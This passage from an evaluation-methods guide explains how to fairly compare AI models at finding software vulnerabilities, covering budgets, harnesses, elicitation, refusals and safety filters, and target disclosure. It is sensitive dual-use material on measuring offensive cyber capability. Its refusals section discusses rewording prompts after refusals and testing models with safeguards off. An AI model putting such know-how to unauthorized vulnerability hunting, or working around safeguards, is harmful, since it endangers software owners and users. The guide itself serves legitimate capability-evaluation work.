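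Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved more tasks, and did so more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could measure this. Testing only at a small budget can therefore miss much of a new model's improvement. The researchers advise evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets, and to compare model generations under the same protocol at matched budgets spanning a large range. None of their benchmarks involves searching real software for unknown flaws, so the gains may differ in size for vulnerability discovery. The advice should still apply there, since Sol's lead over Grok also grew with the budget.

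A single small budget is reasonable for tracking a trend but a poor basis for judging how dangerous a particular model is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate this measure. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and that recent models gain the most from larger limits.

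Readers often cannot tell what budget was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### DeepBinary: seven models and three million tokens each

The Windows kernel study, which introduced the DeepBinary benchmark in November 2026, is the clearest published example of yield curves for vulnerability discovery. Each campaign gave one model one compiled component of the Windows kernel, a disassembler (a tool that turns machine code into a readable form), a debugger and a pair of test machines without internet access. The harness kept the agent working until it had written 3 million output tokens, and an automated judge then decided which reports counted. Seven models each searched the same 12 targets once. The 84 campaigns took 2,030 hours of agent time, about a day each, and cost $26,023 at list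 prices.

| Model | Unique bugs by 2M tokens | Unique bugs by 3M tokens | Total cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 4 | $92 | $23 |

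The costs cover only model use. They leave out the judge, the test machines, and some usage that the agents did not record.

At equal output tokens, the order is Sol, Opus, Grok, and DeepSeek. Matching the number of runs gives the same order, because every model ran 12 campaigns. By cost per bug, DeepSeek is first, Luna second, Sol third, and Opus sixth. Luna ranks second even though it found only four bugs, so cost per bug is of little use by itself.

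Which model finds more bugs for the same money depends on the budget. DeepSeek found 19 bugs for $208. Sol's first million tokens per campaign cost about $1,500 in total and produced 51 bugs. If Sol found those bugs at an even rate, it would have found about seven for $208, so DeepSeek probably leads at $200. Sol found 116 bugs for $4,300, the highest count any model reached, but it is not known how many DeepSeek would find for that amount.

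Sol leads Opus whether budgets are matched in tokens or dollars. Sol found about twice as many bugs as Opus with the same number of output tokens and less than half the money. With its full budget, Opus found only five more bugs than Sol had found in its first million tokens, at 6.7 times the cost. The two models ran in different harnesses, so the comparison is between two systems, each a model together with its harness.

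DeepSeek found 10 bugs in its first million tokens per campaign, 7 in its second and 2 in its third, so its average price of $11 per bug is a poor guide to what it would find with a larger budget. The $4,318 spent on Sol would buy 393 bugs only if that price held. If each interval cost the same, about $69, DeepSeek's price per new bug rose from $7 to $10 and then to $35. By the same kind of estimate, Sol's bugs in its last interval cost about $33 each. DeepSeek was therefore no longer cheaper by the end, though its $35 estimate rests on two bugs and is very uncertain. The share of DeepSeek's reports that were unique bugs also fell, from all 10 in the first interval to 2 of 6 in the last.

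If DeepSeek's yield kept falling as fast as it did between the second interval and the third, it would find less than one more bug, however large the budget. Starting new campaigns might work better than continuing old ones, because a fresh agent may explore different code. The Windows kernel study ran DeepSeek only once on each target, so it cannot show how many new bugs a second run would find.

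Extrapolation can also underestimate what a larger budget would find. Sol found 51 bugs in its first million tokens per campaign, 22 in its second and 43 in its third. Anyone who had stopped after 2 million tokens would have seen the yield fall by more than half and would probably have predicted another fall.

### Hindsight in the cost of one bug

In the OpenBSD search, the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the whole campaign of about a thousand runs cost under $20,000. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw, so a fairer figure divides the campaign's cost by the number of findings. Carlini and colleagues describe the other findings as "several dozen". If that means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $833 for 24 findings or $417 for 48. If triage rejected some of them, the cost per confirmed finding would be higher.

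Someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as that one would have to count the entire campaign. The expected cost of a particular result is the cost of a run divided by the chance that a run succeeds:

$20 ÷ (1/1,000) = $20,000

One success in a thousand runs gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. In another campaign, several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

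These figures don't show that Mythos Preview is more expensive than Sol, which found bugs at an average cost of $37 each, because the targets and the rules for what counted as a finding were different.

The same mistake can make a cheap model look better than it is. In the AISLE test, small models analysed the flaws after Fort's team had isolated the relevant code. The cost of those queries excludes the cost of finding that code, which accounted for most of the spending in the Mythos Preview campaign.

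### Replaying finished runs under a lower cap

A team that has logged the spending in each run can find out what the results would have been on a smaller budget without running anything again. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did this with 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Most of the agents could spend up to $2.10 on each attempt. The researchers later counted an attempt as a failure if it had cost more than $0.80.

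| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 36 points at the lower cap and by 20 at the higher one. Both figures come from the same runs, so variation between runs cannot explain the smaller lead at the higher cap.

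Replay can't show how a model would perform on a budget above the original cap. The researchers limited the DeepSeek V4 Pro run to $0.75, which is the only reason the model seems to gain nothing from more money.

Replay also cannot show how an agent would behave if it were told its budget was small. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents about the cost limits, so each agent would presumably have worked the same way until a lower cap stopped it. An agent told that it had $0.80 might go straight to the most likely flaw. If real users will tell the agent its budget, the team needs new runs at each cap.

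A single long run also cannot show what several short runs would find with the same budget, but a team can estimate this from repeated runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that used a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where it helped only at total budgets of 23 million tokens or more. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with it. Splitting suits vulnerability discovery in that a crash can show which attempt succeeded, but the short runs may also keep finding the same easy bugs. A team should therefore either decide in advance whether to split the budget or test both ways.

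### When more spending finds nothing more

Spending more on the same model sometimes produces no clear improvement. Besides the hacking challenges, Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on 31 questions from a defensive exercise, in which the agent searches security logs to investigate an intrusion. When they doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points.

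That result partly reflects a cap that didn't matter. Total spending was lower under the higher cap ($39.29) than under the lower one ($43.50). Some runs also reached a separate limit of 250 messages, 8 of 93 under the lower cap and 14 of 93 under the higher one. Two models with the same cap may spend very different amounts, so a study should report each campaign's actual spending as well as its cap.

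A more expensive model sometimes finds more vulnerabilities and sometimes finds fewer. Tal and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex Security scanner with three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol cost 35 times as much as Luna but matched 34 of the 108 known vulnerabilities, while Luna matched 45. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 cost 4.2 times as much as Sonnet 5 and matched 85 vulnerabilities to Sonnet 5's 73. The cost per matched vulnerability ranged from $0.47 with Luna to $21.92 with Sol.

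The surprising result for Sol depends heavily on the scoring. Tal and colleagues gave credit only if the reported location was within two lines of the correct one, and Codex Security often pointed to a line slightly above it. With a tolerance of ten lines, Sol, the more expensive model, would have matched more than Luna (71 versus 61). For most buyers, ten extra matches would still not justify paying 35 times the price.

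They also ran Opus 5 at a lower reasoning effort, which cost about half as much and matched 81 vulnerabilities, compared with 85 at the higher setting. They ran each of these configurations once per application, and they cite evidence that an agent's token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, so the cost ratios are rough. Token totals are even harder to compare across companies because Anthropic and OpenAI account for cached input differently.

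The harness can matter as much as the model. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro triggered a crash in all ten tasks for $8.58 in one harness, but in only five for $49.34 in another. The less successful run may have cost more partly because an agent that succeeds can stop, while one that is failing may keep spending until it reaches its two-hour limit. A plot of spending against success across different systems therefore shouldn't be read as a yield curve, which tracks one model in one harness as its budget grows.

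### Choosing the range

No source gives a standard procedure for setting the range of budgets. The following one draws on the studies above.

1. Decide whose budget matters. A volunteer maintainer may have $200 and a government may have millions. This settles the main unit and gives a first guess at the range.
2. Run a small pilot on targets that will not be in the main study, with every model and a generous cap.
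3. Set the bottom of the range near the point where the models start to find anything. Below it, every model scores zero and the comparison is uninformative. In DeepBinary's separate tool experiments, among campaigns that found a bug with the default disassembler, Sol's first typically came after about 160,000 output tokens.
4. Set the top at the largest budget that the decision involves, or at the point where all the curves have levelled off if that comes first. Write down the rule for "levelled off" beforehand, for example that two successive doublings each added less than 5% to the count. Asking for two reduces the risk of stopping during a temporary lull like Sol's.
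5. If the money runs out while a curve is still rising, describe the count as a lower bound on what the model can find.
6. Space the checkpoints by ratio, such as 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, because gains usually shrink as the budget grows.
7. Remove other limits, such as caps on messages or time, or set them high enough that they rarely take effect. Decide whether the harness should restart an agent that stops early.
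8. Choose the budget for the headline result before the main runs begin. Otherwise a team can pick the point on the curve where its preferred model looks best.
9. Log every kind of token, the running time and the cost of tools, so that readers can redraw the curves in another unit.

If step 1 leaves two plausible units, the team should report both. If one model leads in both, as Sol leads Opus in tokens and dollars, a buyer can prefer it under either unit. If the order changes, the report should give the budget at which it changes, because a buyer needs that figure.

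The range determines most of the study's cost. In DeepBinary, the first million tokens per campaign cost $8,400 across all seven models, and the full 3 million cost $26,023. Stopping at one million would have ranked Sol, Opus, Grok and DeepSeek in the same order for about a third of the money, but it would have missed the 43 bugs Sol found in the last million tokens, when Grok found one and DeepSeek found two.

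## Making the harness fair to each model

Giving two models the same budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the harness may suit one of them better. A team can run every model in a common harness or run each model in the harness where it works best, but the two approaches estimate different things.

### One common harness or the best for each

In a common harness, the prompts, tools and control loop stay the same and only the model changes. The difference in yield is the model uplift in that harness. A security team that already has a harness needs this figure to decide whether to replace its model.

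To compare models at their best, a team first looks for a good harness for each one. The result is closer to what each model can do, which suits a decision about restricting access, since a capable attacker would not keep using a harness that works badly. But because the harness changes along with the model, a gap between two models may only mean that one engineer found a better set of tools. Each result also reflects only the best harness anyone has found so far.

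A common harness can favor some models over others, because models use the same tools differently. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave several models a tool for looking up which functions in a program call which others. GPT-5.5 used it on all 70 batches of files, while Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, used it on only 6 of 64. An old harness can also hold back a new model. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite the security company XBOW, which had to rewrite its prompts for Opus 4.7 before it saw that model's gains.

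A bare harness can still make the comparison unfair by exaggerating the gap between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities without special tools, a custom harness or specialised prompts. A model like that loses little in a bare harness, but a weaker model may lose a lot.

Some studies fall between the two approaches. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, every model had the same disassembler, debugger and test machines, but Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, Grok 4.7 in Grok Build, and the other five models in OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM worked inside another company's coding agent, which may have held them back. The choice of agent can't explain all the differences in results, because the five models in Codex each found between 4 and 116 unique bugs.

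### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed design runs every model in every harness. In this invented example, engineers tuned harness 1 for an old model, A, and harness 2 for a new model, B. The table gives the mean number of confirmed findings per campaign, and every campaign had the same budget.

| | Harness 1 (tuned for A) | Harness 2 (tuned for B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 12 |
| Model B | 16 | 30 |
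| B minus A | −4 | +18 |

The new model is 4 findings behind in one harness and 18 ahead in the other. With each model in its better harness, B leads by 30 − 20 = 10. The interaction is the amount by which the gap between the models changes with the harness:

interaction = (30 − 12) − (16 − 20) = 22

If the interaction is close to zero, the choice of harness hardly affects the comparison, and the team can report a single uplift. If it is large but B leads in both harnesses, only the size of B's lead depends on the harness. Here B leads in one harness and trails in the other, so the team can't say which model is better without naming the harness. The average gap of 7 would mislead readers, because it describes neither harness.

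The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose A finds 10 vulnerabilities and B finds 20 in one harness, while A finds 20 and B finds 40 in the other. The difference grows from 10 to 20, but the ratio stays at 2. A team should calculate the interaction on the same scale as its estimand.

Interactions also take more campaigns to measure. If every cell has the same number of campaigns and the same spread, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gap, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many campaigns. Crossing seven models with three harnesses means filling 21 cells instead of 7. A smaller design runs only the two or three models that the decision depends on in all three harnesses, and the rest in one.

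*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used part of a crossed design. Five models attempted the same 60 tasks in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a harness that doesn't belong to any of the models' developers. In each task, the agent had to produce an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a particular branch in its code. This is one of the skills that vulnerability discovery needs, but the tasks didn't require the agent to find a flaw. The table shows pass rates when the agent could check how close each input came to the target.

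| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |

GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek by 6.7 points in Claude Code but trails it by 10.7 in Terminus 2, a swing of 17.4 points. That reversal could partly be luck, because each model tried each task only once and the lead in Claude Code amounts to four tasks. The overall drop is much harder to attribute to luck, because four of the five models scored more than 20 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, where the best and worst of them were about 18 points apart.

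A company's own harness isn't necessarily the best one for its model. Kimi-K2.6 passed 16.7% of tasks in Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max passed 13.3% in Qwen Coder. Shi and colleagues point out that both models did better there than in Terminus 2. But both passed more than twice as many tasks in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, as in their own companies' harnesses. Kimi-K2.6 did worse in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code even though it made more tool calls, with a median of 242.5 per task compared with 68. The study limited each task to 24 hours but did not match tokens, so some of the differences between harnesses may come from token use.

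### Who gains from a better prompt

In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde published the most direct study of how a harness affects different models at finding vulnerabilities. They scanned 150 source files from one fixed version of a production system they call Conduit, which passes requests between applications and language models. The code was public, but the vulnerabilities they counted were not, so no model could have learned them from a published report.

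The harness was DeepSec, which is open source and works in three steps. A pattern search picks out files that may contain a flaw, an agent investigates them in batches, and the same model then rechecks its own reports in a new session. The reports that survived the recheck went through deduplication, independent review and, for new findings, a working demonstration.

Their first experiment ran 24 combinations of a model and a runner, the coding agent that DeepSec uses to drive the model. Each combination searched the code twice. Together they found 265 distinct vulnerabilities, of which the best combination found 160 over its two runs and 38 turned up in only one combination. The yields and costs varied widely:

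| Model | Runner | Mean confirmed vulnerabilities per run | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 105.5 | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | mini-SWE-agent | 96.0 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.0 | $0.87 |
| Composer-2.5 | Cursor | 91.5 | $0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 86.5 | $1.25 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 76.5 | $1.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | mini-SWE-agent | 21.0 | $0.01 |
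| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | mini-SWE-agent | 11.5 | $0.39 |

The costs exclude the later review and the demonstrations. Because the models ran in five different runners, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 may partly reflect the runner. Comparisons among the 15 models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent, are more direct because those models share a runner. Their yields still ranged from 11.5 to 121.

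The second experiment kept each model in its own runner and varied the DeepSec prompt. The minimal prompt is a few lines of instructions to review the source code for vulnerabilities without running anything. The engineered prompt gives the model the role of an expert who thinks like an attacker, and adds a severity scale, a table of about 27 kinds of flaw, a list of common ways to bypass login checks, and advice on ruling out false alarms.

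Galea Curmi and Wilde then added program context to the engineered prompt. The main version of this context came from CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a queryable database. The context listed where requests enter the program, which functions call which, where an attacker controls the input, and which sensitive operations that input might reach.

The table shows mean confirmed vulnerabilities per run, with the cost of a run in brackets. For the last column, a critical vulnerability scores 5, a high one 4, a medium one 3 and a low one 2.

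| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt plus context | Severity-weighted change, minimal prompt to prompt plus context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($99.70) | 86.5 ($108.20) | 80.0 ($107.30) | +2% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6.40) | 91.5 ($19.90) | 87.0 ($5.10) | +20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13.30) | 71.5 ($70.80) | 42.0 ($24.10) | +36% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) | +86% |

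The three weaker models gained about the same number of severity points: 46.5 for Gemma, 42.5 for GLM and 50.5 for Composer. Among these three, the percentage gains in the last column are larger for weaker models mainly because those models started from lower scores. GPT-5.5 was the exception, gaining only 6 points.

The prompt and the context changed together in that comparison, so the percentages don't measure the value of context. The engineered prompt alone raised the yield of all four models. Adding context to it helped only Gemma, and GLM lost 29.5 vulnerabilities. However, the runs with the engineered prompt alone came from the first experiment, and for GLM and Composer they cost about three to five times as much as the runs with any kind of context. Some of GLM's apparent loss may therefore come from a smaller effective budget, although differences in billing could explain part of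 the gap in cost.

Two runs per cell are also too few for precise estimates. With the CodeQL context, GLM found 29 vulnerabilities in one run and 55 in the other. GPT-5.5 found 10 fewer than with the minimal prompt in the first run and 10 more in the second, so its average did not change.

GPT-5.5 might still benefit from other context. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried six kinds, having chosen the CodeQL version in advance as their main test. With a similar map of the code from a different tool, GPT-5.5 averaged 91 vulnerabilities, 11 more than with the minimal prompt. This result justifies another test but doesn't replace the 2%, because picking the best of six results afterwards would overstate the gain.

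The same models were also tested on 21 files from other C and C++ projects, each with a known vulnerability, to see whether the effect carried over. Every model found one or two more vulnerabilities with the CodeQL context than with the base harness. These gains are in the same direction as the earlier result, but they are small, the vulnerabilities were already public, and the agents were told which file to examine.

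The more important result for measuring uplift is that the gap between two models depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many vulnerabilities as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the engineered one. GLM-5.1 spent five times as much with the engineered prompt as with the minimal one, though still less than GPT-5.5. Against Composer, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 7.5 with the minimal prompt and behind by 5 with the engineered one. A developer could choose the prompt that favored its own model and still truthfully say that both models had received the same instructions.

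### Adding and removing tools

DeepBinary includes separate experiments on how tools affect discovery. They used only GPT-6 Sol, with 2 million output tokens per campaign, and each run covered all 12 Windows targets. In the baseline, Sol had the free disassembler Ghidra and symbols, which are the original names of functions and data.

| Tools | Runs | Mean unique bugs per run | Change from baseline |
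|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with symbols | 3 | 70 | – |
| IDA Pro with symbols | 3 | 85 | +22% |
| Binary Ninja with symbols | 3 | 87 | +24% |
| Ghidra without symbols | 1 | 44 | −37% |
| No disassembler server | 1 | 23 | −67% |

Without the disassembler server, Sol found 57% to 83% fewer bugs (95% interval). It could still disassemble code with its debugger and write its own scripts, but half of its campaigns found nothing. It found 23 bugs in total, about as many as Grok 4.7 found in the main study with the server and the same token budget. A poor set of tools can thus eliminate the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one.

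The loss from removing symbols is less certain, with an interval of 4% to 54%. The loss came entirely from the filesystem drivers. For the other targets, the estimate was a slight gain, but the interval was too wide to show an effect in either direction.

The effect of the disassembler depends on the token budget. After 1 million tokens, Sol had found 46 bugs with Ghidra, 46 with IDA Pro and 41 with Binary Ninja, so IDA Pro and Binary Ninja showed an advantage over Ghidra only in the second million. Even at 2 million, the intervals for both differences from Ghidra just include zero. The experiments used only one model, so they can't show whether better tools would narrow or widen the gap between models.

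Shi and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code with and without a tool that reports how close an input is to its target. The average pass rate rose from 19.3% to 36.4% with the tool, but the gains varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 8.3% to 35.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max went only from 50.0% to 55.0%. Kimi-K3 was well ahead of DeepSeek without the tool, at 25.0%, but the two tied at 35.0% with it.

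A harness made for one kind of flaw can matter more than the choice of model. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a harness for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. A cheap model, Haiku 4.5, proposes possible flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 then tries to write an input that triggers each one. The harness reports a flaw only if a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, confirms it. On 100 projects, with every system directed to the file containing a known flaw, Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities. At similar cost, Opus 4.7 found 55 using Claude Code and 31 using Sorcar, another general agent, while GPT-5.5 found 39 using Codex.

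This is strong evidence for the value of that system, but it is of little help in comparing the models. Hou and colleagues built Revelio for this task and compared it with general coding agents. The four totals don't show how Opus 4.7 would have done inside Revelio, a combination that a crossed design would test.

More elaborate harnesses don't always do better. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The simplest methods worked best. This result may differ from Revelio's because logic bugs rarely cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect, so a harness has no equivalent of the sanitizer for testing guesses. A team looking for the best harness for each model should therefore try a simple one too.

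### Equal elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. DeepBinary and Shi et al. both put models into existing coding agents without tuning a harness for each one. No standard procedure exists for making elicitation effort equal across models, but these rules address the problems above.

1. Start every model from the same point. If a harness already contains months of work on one model, give the other models time to catch up or describe the comparison as one between systems.
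2. Set the same allowance for each model, such as 40 hours of an engineer's time and $2,000 of model use. Limiting only the money would let engineers try far more variations with a cheap model, and limiting only the hours would let them run an expensive one without restraint.
3. Have the same people tune every model, and alternate between models. An engineer who finishes with one before starting the next will bring along everything learned from the first. Another option is to let each developer tune its own model under the same limits.
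4. Tune on targets that will not appear in the main study, and freeze the harness before the main runs start. If an engineer tries 20 prompts on the final targets and keeps the highest score, part of that score will be luck.
5. Treat reasoning effort as one of the settings to tune. In *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.1 passed 25.0% of tasks at low effort and 38.3% at high effort with the progress tool. In a token-matched study the highest setting may not be the best, because it uses up the budget faster.
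6. Try any change that helps one model on all the others.
7. Record every change in an effort log, including those that failed.

A short, invented log shows what it can reveal:

| Model | Hours spent | Change | Findings on tuning targets | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Add a debugger | 8 → 11 | Yes |
| B | 5 | Add a debugger | 12 → 13 | Yes |
| A | 14 | List common flaw types in the prompt | 11 → 10 | No |
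| B | 15 | Restart agents that stop early | 13 → 19 | Yes |

The engineers spent nearly the same time on each model, but they never tried the restart rule on A. They should try it before the main study, because the rule accounts for most of B's lead. The log also shows that B was still improving when the work stopped, so more tuning may raise its result further. The full log should include the tokens and money spent on each change, since that spending doesn't appear in the final campaigns.

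Equal effort does not guarantee equally good harnesses, since some models are harder to work with and some engineers have more luck. If the decision depends on the most a model could do, a team may reasonably put more work into a difficult model. It should then publish two results, one at equal effort and one with the extra work.

### Refusals and safety filters

A model can also score lower because it refuses to search for vulnerabilities or because its provider blocks the request. This difference in access may have nothing to do with skill. SC Media reported Anthropic's warning that blocking suspicious traffic in real time would create friction for legitimate research. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that a company looking for bugs in its own software had to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for adjusted safeguards or keep running into errors.

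Each arm of a comparison therefore needs a stated level of access. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet do this in their patching study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, which tested GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The date matters too, because these programmes change. By October 2026, Anthropic had merged its verification program and Project Glasswing into three access tiers, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

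Whether a refused run counts as a failure depends on the question:

- For what an ordinary customer would get, count it as a failure, but keep any findings it made before the refusal and leave its cost in the total.
- For what an approved security team would get, first obtain approved access for every model that offers it, then count any remaining refusals as failures.
- For what a model could do without its safeguards, test a version with the safeguards off. Without one, the measured yield is only a lower bound.
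- If a run stops because of a network fault or a provider outage, repeat it under a rule that applies equally to every model.

Dropping refused runs without saying so can reverse a result. Suppose two models each run 20 campaigns. The old model has 36 confirmed findings, or 1.8 per campaign. The new model refuses 5 campaigns and has 30 confirmed findings in the other 15. Its average is 1.5 if the refusals count as zero, which is worse than the old model, but 2.0 if the team drops them, which is better.

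The same issue arises when runs end without a score and the reason is unclear. Shi and colleagues leave such trials out of their pass rates, so some of their configurations have fewer than 60 valid trials. If the harness or the model caused the missing scores, leaving those trials out inflates that configuration's pass rate. A team can check how much this matters by recalculating the results with every unscored trial counted as a failure.

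Partial refusals are easier to overlook. Safeguards may pass some requests to a weaker model while the campaign still produces a normal-looking report. The harness should log which model answered each request, where the provider reveals it, and the wording of any refusal. It should also give every model the same number of retries and count them against that model's budget. Rewording a prompt after a refusal is a form of tuning, so it should be recorded in the effort log and has to stop when the main runs begin.

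## Choosing targets that do not favour one model

Two models with equal budgets and equally good harnesses can still face searches of unequal difficulty, because one model's target has easier bugs or because someone has already done part of its search. AISLE reported success with small models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Semgrep tested models on two of the same flaws and reported that even leading models failed without very revealing hints. The results differ mostly because the two companies did different amounts of the search in advance.

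### The AISLE and Semgrep tests

Fort and his team at AISLE isolated the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and sent it to eight models, with context about what the function does and where its input comes from. Each model answered a single request without tools. All eight detected the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

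The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models recovered the full explanation, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints and describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD's fixed code. Fort's team then ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. If a model gives the same answer for both versions, its detection of the real flaw carries little information.

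AISLE also tried more than 25 models on a short, harmless program that resembles a common database flaw. Many large models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly called it vulnerable, while the small GPT-OSS-20b got it right. GPT-OSS-120b, the most reliable model on the FreeBSD code, also got it wrong. A model's ranking on one snippet is evidently a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covered the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws with five models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight runs on the whole file and eight on the single function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. (Even that is a small hint, since it implies that there is one.)

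None of the 80 whole-file runs gave a completely correct answer, but Semgrep's run-by-run tables show some partial successes. In 3 runs, the model reported the right function as its main finding and gave part of the right explanation. In 18 more, it mentioned the right function but put a different bug first. A harness that tested each suspected bug by running the program might have turned some of those 18 mentions into findings.

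Isolating the function raised the number of correct main findings on the FreeBSD flaw from 0 to 8 in 8 runs for Opus 4.6, and from 2 to 8 for GPT-5.4. The model, the flaw and the number of runs stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence in either test that choosing the code in advance accounts for much of a model's success.

DeepSeek R1 found the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's test but did badly in Semgrep's, even with the function isolated. AISLE's added context may explain the gap, as may differences in the model version or scoring. Three of DeepSeek's eight responses in Semgrep's test were empty. Semgrep counted the other five as misses in its summary, but in its table it credited at least two of them with the right mechanism.

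Semgrep reported no test on fixed or harmless code, even though it puts an acceptable false-positive rate first in its list of what matters. Its test therefore can't show whether its models wrongly flagged safe code less often than AISLE's did.

Both companies had a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE sold a discovery system that works with many models, so it benefited if buyers believed that the choice of model matters little. (Cohere, an AI company, bought AISLE in November 2026.) Semgrep sells a static analyser, and it concluded that narrowing the search with conventional analysis first works better than giving a model whole files. But Semgrep's experiment supplied a function already known to be faulty, so it doesn't show that a static analyser would have picked out that function.

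AISLE's test supports the claim that many cheap models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw once somebody has isolated it. It doesn't show that they could discover it at an acceptable false-report rate. Fort argues that a good harness would supply isolated code anyway, but it would also supply all the other functions. In a file with 200 functions and one flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of sound functions would produce about ten false reports for one real finding. At the two-thirds rate measured on the fixed FreeBSD code, it would produce about 133. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a fixed function looks much like a faulty one.

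Semgrep's test supports the claim that a plain prompt and a handful of runs are rarely enough to find these flaws in a whole file. It doesn't show that the models can't find them, because zero successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs with tools. Neither company ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions as the other models, so neither test measures the gap between them.

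### A ladder of disclosure

Evaluators can vary how much they tell a model about a flaw before it starts, using a series of levels that each reveal more than the last.

| Rung | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | All the code, with no pointer to a flaw | Choose where to look, find the flaw and explain it |
| File | The name or contents of the faulty file | Find the flaw within the file |
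| Function | The faulty function | Decide whether it is faulty, and why |
| Hint | The function and a clue, such as the kind of mistake to consider | Confirm the suspicion and fill in the details |
| Full description | An account of the flaw | Check that the account is right |

Anthropic's OpenBSD campaign was on the top rung. Semgrep's two experiments were on the file and function rungs, and AISLE's tests were between the function and hint rungs.

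Every arm of a comparison has to start with the same information about where the vulnerability is. Otherwise a model that was given the vulnerable function may look as good as one that had to search the repository. Tests that give the model more information are still useful for studying recognition or triage, as long as researchers report what the model was given and don't call the outcome discovery.

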